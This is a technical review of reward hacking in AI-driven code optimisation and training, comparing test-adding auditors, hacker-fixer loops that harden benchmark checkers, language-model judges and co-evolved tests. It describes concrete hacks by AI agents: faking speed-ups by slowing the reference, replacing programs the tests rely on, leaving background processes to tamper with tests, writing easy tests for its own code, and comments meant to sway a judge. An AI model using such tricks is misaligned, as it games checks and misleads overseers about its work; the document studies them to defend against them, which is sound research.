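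But a store that truncates every value to 100 bytes would pass, because it makes the same mistake in both runs, and so would a store that returns "empty" for every request. Relations work best alongside a few tests whose expected outputs are certain.

Tracing each test to a clause of the specification catches over-strict tests that a check against a reference misses. The auditor has to quote the sentence that the test enforces. For the power-cut test, the closest sentence allows the store to lose a second of writes, which contradicts the test. The auditor should then rewrite the test to wait more than a second before killing the store.

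But the same rule would reject a good test for an unwritten invariant, such as one that checks whether the store keeps answering requests during a backup. It doesn't help with an ambiguous clause either, since a test that writes 101 bytes and a test that forbids it can both quote "value size: 100 bytes". And a test can quote the right clause and still contain a bug, like the one that had escape the wrong way round.

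When a requirement is unwritten or ambiguous, the auditor has to ask a person a question such as "May the store refuse writes for two seconds while it saves a backup?" If the owner says no, the answer should go into the specification, perhaps as a limit of 50 milliseconds on any put, so that later tests can quote it. But the owner can't answer questions that nobody thinks to ask, and may be a poor judge of test code. Someone who reads that a test "renames the keys at random" could easily approve it without noticing that the new keys all still fit in the array. It makes sense to ask the owner what the store should do, and to check the test by running it on a store that does this and one that doesn't.

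## How does adding tests compare with attacking the checker or judging the code?

An auditor like Jitskit's writes tests against the hacks it finds in the candidates, so at least one candidate has to use a hack before a test can block it. The owner could instead have an agent attack the checker before the search starts or between runs, and repair the weaknesses this exposes. A third option is to have a language model judge each candidate's code and give no credit for hacks, without adding any tests.

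### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, attack and repair the checkers used in benchmarks and training. They first told three leading models to pass the checks on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models could not read the checkers' source code, but they still succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. One task was to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. An agent could pass by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that always prints the expected text.

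Counts like this are uncertain because an agent told to cheat sometimes solves the task honestly. A language-model judge classed a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as honest solutions, and Zhong and colleagues discarded those. Rajan found the same in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. When the attacking model had not seen the developers' fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix, since the shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the right one. The count also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch past the tests on 22.4 per cent of Rajan's tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent. Newer models would probably raise the 16 per cent too.

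The loop has a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets three attempts per round to earn full marks without doing the task. If one succeeds, the fixer studies the attack and edits the checker to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly against the edited checker. If the solver passes, the edit stays. If not, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with the solver's log. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds. For the key-value store, the hacker might submit the array that never compares keys, and the fixer might add test keys from the full range. The solver would then write an ordinary hash table to confirm that a correct store can still pass.

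Zhong and colleagues added two features that help the loop find and fix more exploits. The hacker can read the checker's source code, but the agents that the checker will later face cannot. On KernelBench, the score is the reference solution's running time divided by the candidate's. One hacker with this access raised its score by slowing down the reference, and recorded a 93,862-fold speed-up. Hackers without the source code did not find this trick in any of 49 attempts. The loop withdraws access for its last rounds, so that the final checker also has to withstand attacks under realistic conditions.

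The other feature is a shared pool of repairs. The 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment all use the same checking code, so a repair made for one task can protect the others. The pool held 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final checker for the first task, a matrix multiplication, contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none written for the first task.

### Why KernelBench was easier to repair than Terminal Bench

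Zhong and colleagues used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both the hacker and the fixer. They then attacked the repaired checkers with stronger models, which were sometimes given a description of a published exploit. The tasks were the first KernelBench task and 77 from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
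|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a published exploit | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro attacking without a hint | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacking without a hint | 61% → 0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro solving the task honestly | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The weaker model's defences therefore held against stronger models on KernelBench, but only partly on Terminal-Bench. A later project, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), seems to have done better. According to Rajan, it runs the loop with the checker in an isolated sandbox and cut Claude Opus 5's success on Terminal-Bench from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

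One reason for the difference is that each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so a repair for one task often does nothing for the next. The published exploits also differed. People devised all eight of those for Terminal Bench, and these tampered with the environment in which the tests run, for example by replacing a program the tests depend on. They could do this because the agent and the tests share a container and have the same permissions. The most successful exploit left a program running in the background to interfere with the tests when they arrived. It worked 87 per cent of the time before the repairs and 73 per cent afterwards. Zhong and colleagues explain that the loop can block only what its hacker discovers, and some of these exploits need a creative leap that agents do not yet make.

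Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the tests. In one, the agent must erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Repairs can also make a checker slightly easier to exploit. In a version of the Terminal Bench experiment where the hacker could not read the source code, the success rate of published exploits rose from 52 to 56 per cent after the repairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs added code to the checker that these exploits could use, without fixing the weaknesses the exploits rely on.

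The KernelBench zeros are impressive but less reassuring for a search that rewards speed. An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times. The Kimi K2.6 kernel that paired predictions with the wrong targets ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch, so it would have counted as a failed attack. The attackers also had no feedback, because Zhong and colleagues generated the attacking kernels once and scored them against every version of the checker. An agent in a search sees its score and can adjust.

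The samples are also small compared with a long search. If none of 49 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. In the earlier selection model, a rate of 2 per cent gave a 64 per cent chance that the fastest of 50 candidates was wrong. The comparison is harsh, since these attackers were told to cheat and most coding agents are not.

### A repair that blocked honest kernels

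To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the existing reference solution. The reference never calls the standard PyTorch function for compiling and loading a custom kernel, even though the task instructions demonstrate it. One repair, meant to stop candidates from inspecting the checker as it ran, disabled a part of Python that this function needs. The loop accepted the repair because the reference still passed. The final checker blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel from both of the stronger models.

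The loop had briefly corrected this mistake. In round 11, the fixer happened to try an honest kernel, saw it fail and narrowed the repair. The acceptance rate for honest kernels then rose to 94 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose to only 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, because a second repair was still blocking many of Claude's kernels. Soon afterwards, the broad version of the first repair came back from the shared pool.

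Zhong and colleagues solved the problem after the run. They showed the fixer an honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest change to the checker that would let it pass. Acceptance returned to 98 per cent for Gemini and 92 per cent for Claude, and all the attacks still failed. The KernelBench column in the table above includes this correction. But when they relaxed the round 5 checker in the same way, the success rate of published exploits rose from 5 to 41 per cent. The change was safe on the final checker, presumably because later repairs blocked those exploits by other means.

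This problem would be worse for a key-value store, where the reference is a plain list. If the only check on a repair is that the list still passes, the fixer could ban threads or direct access to memory, which every fast store needs, without anyone noticing. A solver that writes a realistic store would expose the ban. But Terminal Bench had a real solver, and the share of honest solutions that passed still fell by 11 percentage points. The solver tries each repair only once, so the loop can keep a repair that accepts one honest approach and rejects another.

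### Checkers that share an environment with the agent

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to whole benchmarks. Its system, BenchJack, works out how a benchmark awards points and looks for eight kinds of flaw. It then builds an exploit that an agent could carry out in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

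A coding agent then repaired each benchmark, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again, and the repair had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. The benchmarks that were hard to repair tended to run the agent and the checker in the same environment, so an agent that could no longer tamper with one file could tamper with another. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". On the four with better isolation, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 per cent, and to zero on two of them. The main results do not show how often the repaired benchmarks accept honest work, so some of the improvement could have come from stricter checkers, as it did on KernelBench.

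They recommend running the checker outside the agent's environment and copying the agent's work out before inspecting it. They also suggest submitting an empty answer to every task, since any score above zero reveals a fault. For the key-value store, the equivalent would be a program that answers "empty" to every get.

Isolation would not have stopped the round-two store from the toy run, however, because that program never interfered with the checker.

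Attacking the checker before a run also doesn't remove the need to look at what agents do during it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trained a model on a large collection of tasks, audited the tasks before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during training. Some fixes closed leaks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests, and others repaired broken tasks.

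Careful manual work leaves gaps in tests too. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks in the new version and got wrong patches past the tests on 23.

### Judging the code without adding a test

A judge reads a candidate that has passed the tests and decides whether it deserves credit. A hack that the judge rejects can no longer win, so judging is a stronger measure than retrospection, which warned the agent about hacks but did not change its score.

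*Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) adds a judge to GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software libraries. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches 95 per cent of a human expert's speed-up. The judge, called HackDetector, gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and written criteria for what counts as a hack. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the majority verdict is used.

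HackDetector classed 30 per cent of all attempts as hacks, averaged over the models. Many of these failed the tests, but hacks that passed made up 18 per cent of attempts, and up to 30 per cent for OpenAI's o3. Most were not very fast, and only 1 to 5 per cent of attempts were hacks that met the benchmark's usual speed threshold. This is evidence against the idea that skipping work nearly always makes a program much faster. But a search that keeps only the fastest program would select from that 1 to 5 per cent.

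Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand while tuning the system. This helps control false alarms, but it can't show how many hacks GPT-5 missed. They do not report an error rate.

Some of the hacks they describe would be easy to turn into tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a patch that selects rows from a table and uses a faster method if the row numbers are consecutive. To save time, it checks only the first, middle and last numbers. When asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A test with that request would reject the patch and any later candidate with the same fault.

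Another of their examples is more debatable. GPT-5 sped up an exponential function for 16-bit numbers by calculating the answers in advance and looking them up. The table covers all 65,536 such numbers, so the lookup gives the right result for every input of that type. Shetty and Jain call it a hack because it speeds up only the case that some tests use, and because it replaces a built-in function with one that lacks some of the original's normal behaviour. An owner who works only with 16-bit numbers might consider it a useful specialisation. As with the 100-byte values, that depends on what the owner needs, but here GPT-5 judges the code using the written criteria, without consulting the owner.

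### When judges do well

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, compares language-model judges with held-out tests. It gives agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, along with test files that the agents can read and edit, and holds back up to ten tests per problem. The judges read the problem and the final program, but not the tests.

The judges did very well on problems with clear rules. GPT-4.1 made no errors on the submissions from two agents, Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no hacks. This evidence is limited because only 12 of the 308 submissions were hacks. People reviewed every submission that some method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the error counts could omit a hack that every method missed.

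GPT-5 missed two hacks on problems with faulty tests. In each case, an agent had written a wrong program to match a wrong expected answer. This looked like an ordinary mistake to a judge that couldn't see the test. Giving the judge the tests, as HackDetector does, should help in such cases.

Gabor and colleagues found that the held-out tests added little to the judges. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were hacks and three were partial solutions, such as programs that solve small cases and guess the rest. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Those four are false alarms in a study of cheating, but someone who wants a working program would reject all 14. For that purpose, the held-out tests were more useful than this comparison suggests. The judge caught three partial solutions by Claude Code that passed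 every test, including the held-out ones.

Contest programs are short, and a judge can compare them with a complete statement of the problem. The code in SWE-bench Verified is much larger, and Rajan cites a study in which a language-model judge recognised malicious patches there with only 55.4 per cent accuracy. A judge also reads the agent's comments, which have no effect on a test. A comment claiming that keys never collide could persuade the judge that the round-two store is safe.

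### Training a judge against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a judge instead of writing instructions for one. They study language models trained with a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like an answer. A hacker learns to get high rewards for answers that don't deserve them, while an auditor learns to recognise those answers. Unlike Jitskit's auditor, which writes tests, this one is a small network that takes the reward model's internal state as input and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine.

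When this contest is over, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a fresh model with a reduced reward,

R_gated = R × A^γ,

where R is the original reward and γ sets how severe the penalty is. For code they used γ = 3. On average, the auditor gave genuine answers 0.82 and exploits 0.19. At those values, a genuine answer keeps 55 per cent of its reward and an exploit keeps 0.7 per cent.

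They tested this on programming problems with visible tests, which a model could pass by hard-coding the answers or tampering with the tests. After ordinary training, GPT-4 classed 61.3 per cent of solutions as hacks. With the auditor, the figure was 19.6 per cent, and the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose slightly, from 34.2 to 35.8 per cent. Before any reward training, the model had hacked 4.2 per cent of the time, so the auditor reduced the increase in hacking but did not eliminate it.

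The auditor also needs training on the kind of hack it has to detect. Beigi and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On code, an auditor trained on code scored 0.84, but auditors trained on flattery or needlessly long answers scored 0.58 and 0.55. All the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work on current coding agents.

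This auditor would be hard to use in a search for speed, because it reads a reward model's internal state and such a search has only tests and a clock. The formula is also risky when the score has no upper limit. GPT-5.5's kernel that returned its input unchanged was timed at 374 times the speed of PyTorch. With A at 0.19, its score would fall to about 2.6. A legitimate kernel that doubled the speed and received an A of 0.82 would score only 1.1, so the hack would still rank higher. A judge in such a search should reject hacks outright instead of reducing their scores.

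### The three approaches side by side

| | Auditor that adds tests | Attack and repair | Judge that withholds credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Candidates to read, and a trusted program for checking new tests | A capable attacker, and varied honest solutions for checking repairs | Written criteria for a hack, or examples for training |
| What it catches | Tricks that candidates have already used, including later versions of them | Tricks that no candidate has tried yet, including tampering with the checker | Tricks that are visible in the code but hard to trigger with a test |
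| What it misses | Tricks the auditor overlooks | Tricks beyond the attacker's ability, and many accidental faults | Honest mistakes, and hacks that look like ordinary code |
| Can its decision be repeated? | Yes, if the test records its random inputs and does not depend on timing | Yes, under the same conditions | Not reliably, since another model or another reading may disagree |
| Cost | About 26 cents per audit in Jitskit's Cachelib run, plus the time to run the tests | About $5,000 in model calls for all of Zhong and colleagues' experiments | At least one model call per candidate judged; Beigi and colleagues' method took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors |

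The costs are not directly comparable. The $5,000 covers hardening runs on more than a hundred tasks as well as the later attacks, so repairing the checker for one store should cost much less. In a search for speed, a judge can also cost less if it reads only the candidates that would become the new best, because the others will not be deployed. It should read each of these before the agent starts to build on it.

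Attack and repair is particularly weak at finding accidental faults. A hacker looks for ways to avoid work, so it has little reason to search for a rare clash between threads, like the one in Jitskit's Cachelib store that damaged three reads in 675 million. A judge might notice that fault in the code, but ten code audits missed it.

Repeatability matters because the owner may need to explain why a fast program lost. A failed test gives the owner an input and a wrong output to inspect, while a judge's verdict rests on an argument that another judge may not accept. When Rajan had two Claude models review 169 possibly incorrect patches, they disagreed about 36.

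### Why a judge can recognise a hack and still approve a broken test

An auditor's new tests also need checking, and it is unsafe to leave this to a judge, even one that is good at recognising hacks. Rajan found that most of the machine-written tests failed on the developers' own fix. Rajan also checked the judge's claims that particular tests would block particular hacks, by running each test on both the fix and the hack. The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that these runs could settle. Even among tests that had already passed on the fix, it was wrong in 16 of 42. Taking the majority of three verdicts can't correct a mistake that the same model makes each time.

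A judge has to check more to approve a test than to recognise a hack. It can recognise the round-two store as a hack just by noticing that `get` never compares keys. To approve a test, it has to work out what two programs will do with a particular input and confirm that the test's setup and expected answer are right. An error in any of these can make the test useless.

Suppose the auditor writes a test called "colliding keys must stay separate". The test puts "ann" under key 5 and "bob" under key 1030, then gets key 5 and expects "ann". The round-two store uses the remainder after dividing the key by 1,024 as the slot, which gives 5 for the first key and 6 for the second. The keys don't collide, so the broken store passes. A judge who fully understands the hack may still approve this test, because its name and structure match the right idea. Running the test on the round-two store would reveal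 the mistake.

Judges are more useful after the programs have run. Of the 873 training patches mentioned at the start of this report, 169 gave a different answer from the developers' fix on a case described in the bug report. Rajan asked a model to review only those 169, so the review could only reduce the number of patches counted as wrong. The model judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless (for example, the same results in another order) and 18 unclear. Counting only the 60 lowers the share of wrong patches from 19.4 per cent to 6.9 per cent, although no person checked the model's labels.

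Many such verdicts can then be turned into tests. Across a larger part of the same training data, Rajan's system found 324 wrong fixes. For 290 of them, it produced a test that passed on the developers' fix and failed on the wrong one. For the other 34, no test supports the model's judgement.

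## What happens when programs and tests are evolved or trained against each other?

Beigi and colleagues trained a judge by having it compete against a hacker. The same kind of contest can produce tests. The test writer, which may be a model or a simple evolutionary process, gets its own score, which rises when a program fails. As the programs improve, it has to find harder tests, which in turn push the programs to improve further. People knew about this method and how it goes wrong long before language models could write code.

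### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes evolving sorting networks against tests. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter lists take less work. For 16 inputs, the shortest known network went from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

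A faulty sorting network can be hard to spot. For example, a three-input network that compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, correctly sorts seven of the eight possible sequences of zeros and ones but turns 1, 1, 0 into 1, 0, 1. Random tests will give this network a high score, but a test writer that has found 1, 1, 0 can make it fail every time.

Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each on a random sample of inputs and breeding from the better half. The best network had 65 steps. After the first few generations, nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. He then added a second population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test cases scored by how many a nearby network failed. With these evolving tests, the best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

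Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. When a flawed design spread through the population, tests that it failed spread too, so the search didn't settle on it. Testing also took less time, because a few hard cases replaced many easy ones.

The comparison is imperfect. The runs with evolving tests lasted tens of thousands of generations, although the others usually stopped improving after a few hundred. Every network also started with the 32 steps that most of the best known designs share. The aim was a short network, but the score measured only how correctly it sorted, and the encoding kept its length between 60 and 120 steps.

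### Counterexamples from a complete verifier

The second older method replaces the competing tests with a verifier that can find any mistake. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), a programmer writes a specification and a sketch, which is a program with some parts left blank. The compiler fills in the blanks and guarantees that the result matches the specification. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) calls the procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A synthesiser fills in the blanks so that the program passes the tests so far. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification, and adds any it finds to the tests.

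Suppose a store must round the length x of each value up to the next multiple of 8 bytes, for lengths from 0 to 15. The sketch is `(x + a) & b`, where a and b are the blanks and `&` keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. The run might go like this:

| Step | Tests so far | Candidate | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `(x + 0) & 0` | Length 9 gives 0 instead of 16 |
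| 2 | 9 → 16 | `(x + 7) & 16` | Length 1 gives 0 instead of 8 |
| 3 | 9 → 16, 1 → 8 | `(x + 7) & 24` | No mistake on any of the 16 lengths |

Two tests were enough to reach a correct program because each came from a mistake that a candidate had actually made. The auditor's tests in Jitskit have the same advantage. But if a complete verifier finds no counterexample, the program is correct for every input in its domain, whereas an auditor can miss faults, as ten code audits did with the same-size writes in Jitskit's Cachelib store.

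However, the verifier guarantees correctness only for inputs in its domain. The program in step 3 returns 0 instead of 32 for a 25-byte value, so a store that later accepted longer values would reserve no space for it. Covering a large domain is also much harder than checking 16 lengths. A store accepts any of 2^64 keys, and commands in any order, so a verifier can't try every case and has to reason about the code. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, extended the procedure to data structures that several threads use at once, which are harder to verify because the order of events also matters.

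### How the contest can fail

Without a complete verifier, progress depends on the programs and tests staying well matched. If the tests become too hard, the programs stop improving. Suppose three key-value stores all lose their data in a crash. The first ignores keys, the second keeps keys apart but can't overwrite a value, and the third does both correctly. If the test writer produces only crash tests, all three score zero, and the agent can't tell from the scores that the third store is the one to build on. Tests that every store passes are just as uninformative.

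Researchers call this *disengagement*. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes rewarding tests for being moderately hard rather than for defeating every program. Its experiments with sorting networks suggest this can help.

Old weaknesses can also return when old tests disappear. Here are two ways to choose a slot in a store that never compares keys:

```
version A:   slot = key & 1023
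version B:   slot = (key >> 10) & 1023
```

Version A uses only the last ten binary digits of the key, so it treats 5 and 1029 as the same key. Version B skips those digits and uses the next ten, which separates 5 from 1029 but treats 5 and 6 as the same key. If only the newest test counts, the agent can pass each new test by switching to the other version. Each switch looks like progress, but the store never improves. If the gate includes both tests, neither version passes.

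Finally, both sides can get better at something the owner doesn't care about. Suppose the test writer earns its reward by making programs crash. The agent may respond with this:

```
get(k):
    try:     return find(k)
    except:  return "empty"
```

If the index is damaged, `find` raises an error and the customer is wrongly told that the data never existed. The test writer can keep inventing stranger inputs and the agent suppressing the errors without the answers becoming more accurate.

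### Code-A1

Recent projects use a contest between programs and tests to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. This changes the models that write the programs and tests, whereas Hillis's contest changed only the networks and tests.

A single model can be trained to write both programs and tests. If it can read the program it is about to test, it can collect the reward for good code by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. Earlier systems prevented it by hiding the program from the test writer, which then had to write general tests that miss the faults of a particular program. Code-A1 instead trains two models. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass, and the test model gets a higher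 reward when they fail, so the test model can read the code without gaining anything from easy tests.

The test model's reward for a group of tests is

R = α × V + (1 − α) × D,

where V is the share of tests that are valid, D measures how hard they are, and α is 0.5. A trusted solution decides which tests are valid. If the program has failed tests on the same problem before, Code-A1 keeps those in a *Mistake Book* and sets

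D = ½ × (P_old − P_new + 1),

where P_old and P_new are the shares of old and new tests that the program passes.

Suppose the program passes 90 per cent of the old tests. The test model writes five new ones, of which four are valid, and the program passes two of those four. Then V is 0.8, D is 0.7 and the reward is 0.75. Five valid tests that the program passes easily would earn 0.725, only 0.025 less. Training works from the differences between rewards, so a small gap can still have an effect, but the formula penalises one invalid test heavily. When validity was removed from the reward by setting α to zero, training became unstable, and a combined measure of the tests' validity and ability to find faults fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

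In one example, a function must list every set of three numbers with a given sum, without repeats. A program passed all the original tests even though it did not skip duplicates. After training, the test model generated the input [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, on which the program returns the same triple twice.

The table shows average scores on three programming benchmarks for models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

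| Model size | Before training | Trained on the dataset's tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 comes first at every size, but its lead over the dataset's tests is never much more than one point. Wang and colleagues describe those tests as human-written, but their problems come from the KodCode collection, and GPT-4o wrote KodCode's solutions and tests, according to *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The comparison may therefore be between two sets of machine-written tests.

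In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of better tests from the effect of changing the tests during training. They froze tests from the trained test model and used them to train a new code model of the smallest size. It averaged 56.75, against 56.95 when the code and test models were trained against each other and 56.23 with the dataset's tests. Most of the small advantage survived with fixed tests, which weakens the claim that tests must keep evolving during training, though the frozen tests came from a model that had itself been trained against a code model.

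Hiding the program from the test model lowered the average more, to 55.00. Removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78. Wang and colleagues attribute that drop to old bugs returning, as with the two versions of the store above. The evidence is mixed because the score fell by three points on one benchmark and rose by 0.6 on another.

### ACE, two-stage training and EvolveCoder

In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the test writer produces only inputs, so the method doesn't need to find the correct outputs. The test writer earns credit for inputs that make some programs crash or run forever while others finish normally. One model writes both the programs and the tests, but it is given only the problem when it writes a test, which leaves little room for collusion between the two roles.

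Huang and colleagues report gains of 3 to 7 percentage points over comparable methods in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. On CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, their smaller model's score rose from 41.7 to 46.7 per cent. A separate comparison of ACE's components gives only 34.8 per cent for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark, so the role of each component is uncertain. Huang and colleagues correctly say that training needs no trusted code, but it still relies on trusted tests, because a program must pass at least 80 per cent of the dataset's tests before the model learns from it. This requirement should limit the damage from programs that merely suppress errors, a form of reward hacking that they warn about.

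Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, change the order of training so that the model learns to write correct tests before it learns to catch wrong programs. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if a trusted solution passes it. The second stage begins once about 75 per cent of the tests meet this condition, and a test must then also make a particular wrong program fail. A small model that started with the second stage earned almost no reward for a long time. One model again writes both the programs and the tests, but it can't raise its programs' reward by writing easy tests, because only the dataset's own tests determine that reward.

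On LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems, the larger model's first-attempt score rose from 28.56 to 37.03 per cent with training. When the trained model wrote 32 programs per problem and chose the one that passed the most tests it had written itself, it scored 48.79 per cent. The untrained model scored 43.01 per cent this way, so much of the improvement from 28.56 to 48.79 comes from writing many programs and choosing among them.

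Xu and colleagues also give a bound on the risk of choosing a wrong program. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests,

P(wrong choice) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − ε)² / 2).

Here ε is the share of tests with a wrong expected answer, and δ is the share of tests that are sound and expose the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If δ is 0.3 higher than ε, the bound requires 143 tests to keep the risk of choosing a wrong program from 32 candidates to at most 5 per cent. The main experiments used only 32 tests, too few for the bound to rule out any level of risk. The bound explains why both sound and revealing tests matter, but it doesn't show that the choice was reliable.

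EvolveCoder changes only the tests, not the programs they check, and finishes doing so before training starts. Ruan and colleagues collected 64 programs for each problem from eight models and had a language model write new tests over three rounds. Some of the new tests target faults that the existing ones miss, and others must distinguish between programs that had passed and failed the same tests until then.

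Over the three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from about 11 to 35, and the share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.80 to 31.22 per cent. A model trained with the final tests gained 4.2 points on average. Training with the initial tests gave 1.8 of those points, so the evolved tests account for the other 2.4. The falling pass rate is weaker evidence that the tests improved, because wrong tests also lower it, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their tests are correct.

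### What carries over to a search for speed

These training projects mostly reward programs for passing tests, so a program that passes them all cannot earn a higher reward. Speed matters only through time limits, which penalise very slow programs but give no extra credit to one that finishes in half the time. Xu and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, so a test can earn its reward by making a slow program run out of time. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to attack programs with inputs of the maximum permitted size, among other methods. The system raised GPT-5.4's first-attempt score on CodeContests from 40.0 to 82.4 per cent without retraining the model, though planning, repair and memory also contributed. Jitskit does reward speed while adding tests, but it does not reward its auditor when stores fail.

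Such a score could reward mistaken tests. Most of the problems in these studies have one right answer for each input, so a test that agrees with the trusted solution is usually fair, but a store can be correct in several ways. The mistaken power-cut test described earlier fails every store that writes in batches. Code-A1's formula would rate that test as both valid and very hard, so it would earn a high reward for rejecting the fastest correct design.

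The benefit of letting the test model read the code is probably the result that transfers best to performance optimisation. In Code-A1, hiding the program from the test model hurt results more than removing the Mistake Book did, and a performance hack is likely to be at least as specific to one program as an ordinary bug.

Xu and colleagues' bound would become less reassuring under optimisation pressure. It depends on the wrong program that is hardest to catch, and a search that keeps fast programs only if they pass the tests will tend to keep wrong programs that are hard to catch. δ may therefore fall as the search goes on, even if the test writer gets no worse.

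The rules for discarding suspicious tests would need to change too. ACE drops a test that every program fails, because the input is probably invalid, and EvolveCoder drops one that fewer than 10 per cent of programs pass. Both rules depend on most mistakes not being shared. In a search for speed, many programs can inherit the same successful hack, because the agent builds new candidates on the fastest old one. If 60 of 64 stores descend from the array that never compares keys, only about 6 per cent will pass a test with keys 5 and 1029, and EvolveCoder's rule would delete the test. Running the test on the reference solution would show that the test is right and the 60 stores are wrong.

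## Should the test set stay fixed or change during a run?

If an auditor can add or delete tests during a run, two candidates may have passed different tests, so comparing their speeds is no longer fair. A fixed test set avoids this problem, but any gaps in it remain until the run ends. The better choice depends on what the owner wants from the run.

### Comparable scores

With a fixed test set, the owner can compare stores from different runs, and others can repeat a run and expect a similar result. The owner can also check every test before the run starts. No faulty test, such as the power-cut test that rejects stores for writing in batches, can enter partway through and steer the search away from the best designs.

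Oved and colleagues knew that the official transaction-scheduling evaluator accepts incomplete schedules, but they kept it "to stay comparable with prior work". The programs had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions, and those that scheduled fewer transactions ranked higher.

| Search strategy | Score of its best program | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |
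| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |

The gap also distorts the averages. Over forty runs, AdaEvolve averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. But two of AdaEvolve's runs ended with the one-transaction schedule. If both scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is lower than the average for either EvoX or OpenEvolve.

Oved and colleagues published the number of scheduled transactions next to the scores, so readers can discount inflated scores. This is a sensible way to handle a faulty benchmark when the aim is to compare search methods, but it would not help someone who wanted to deploy the scheduler.

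### Closing a gap during the run

An evolving test set can block a hack before the agent builds more candidates on it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tests*, make a broader case for changing tests, based on bug repair. There, a model writes the tests from a bug report it may have misunderstood. If those tests stay fixed, they can accept many wrong patches and reject correct ones.

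Li and colleagues' system, Agent-CoEvo, keeps one population of patches and another of tests, and runs every patch against every test in each round. A patch's fitness is the number of tests it passes multiplied by the number of patches with exactly the same results. A test's fitness is the total fitness of the patches that pass it. They report that the system beat comparable ones on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports.

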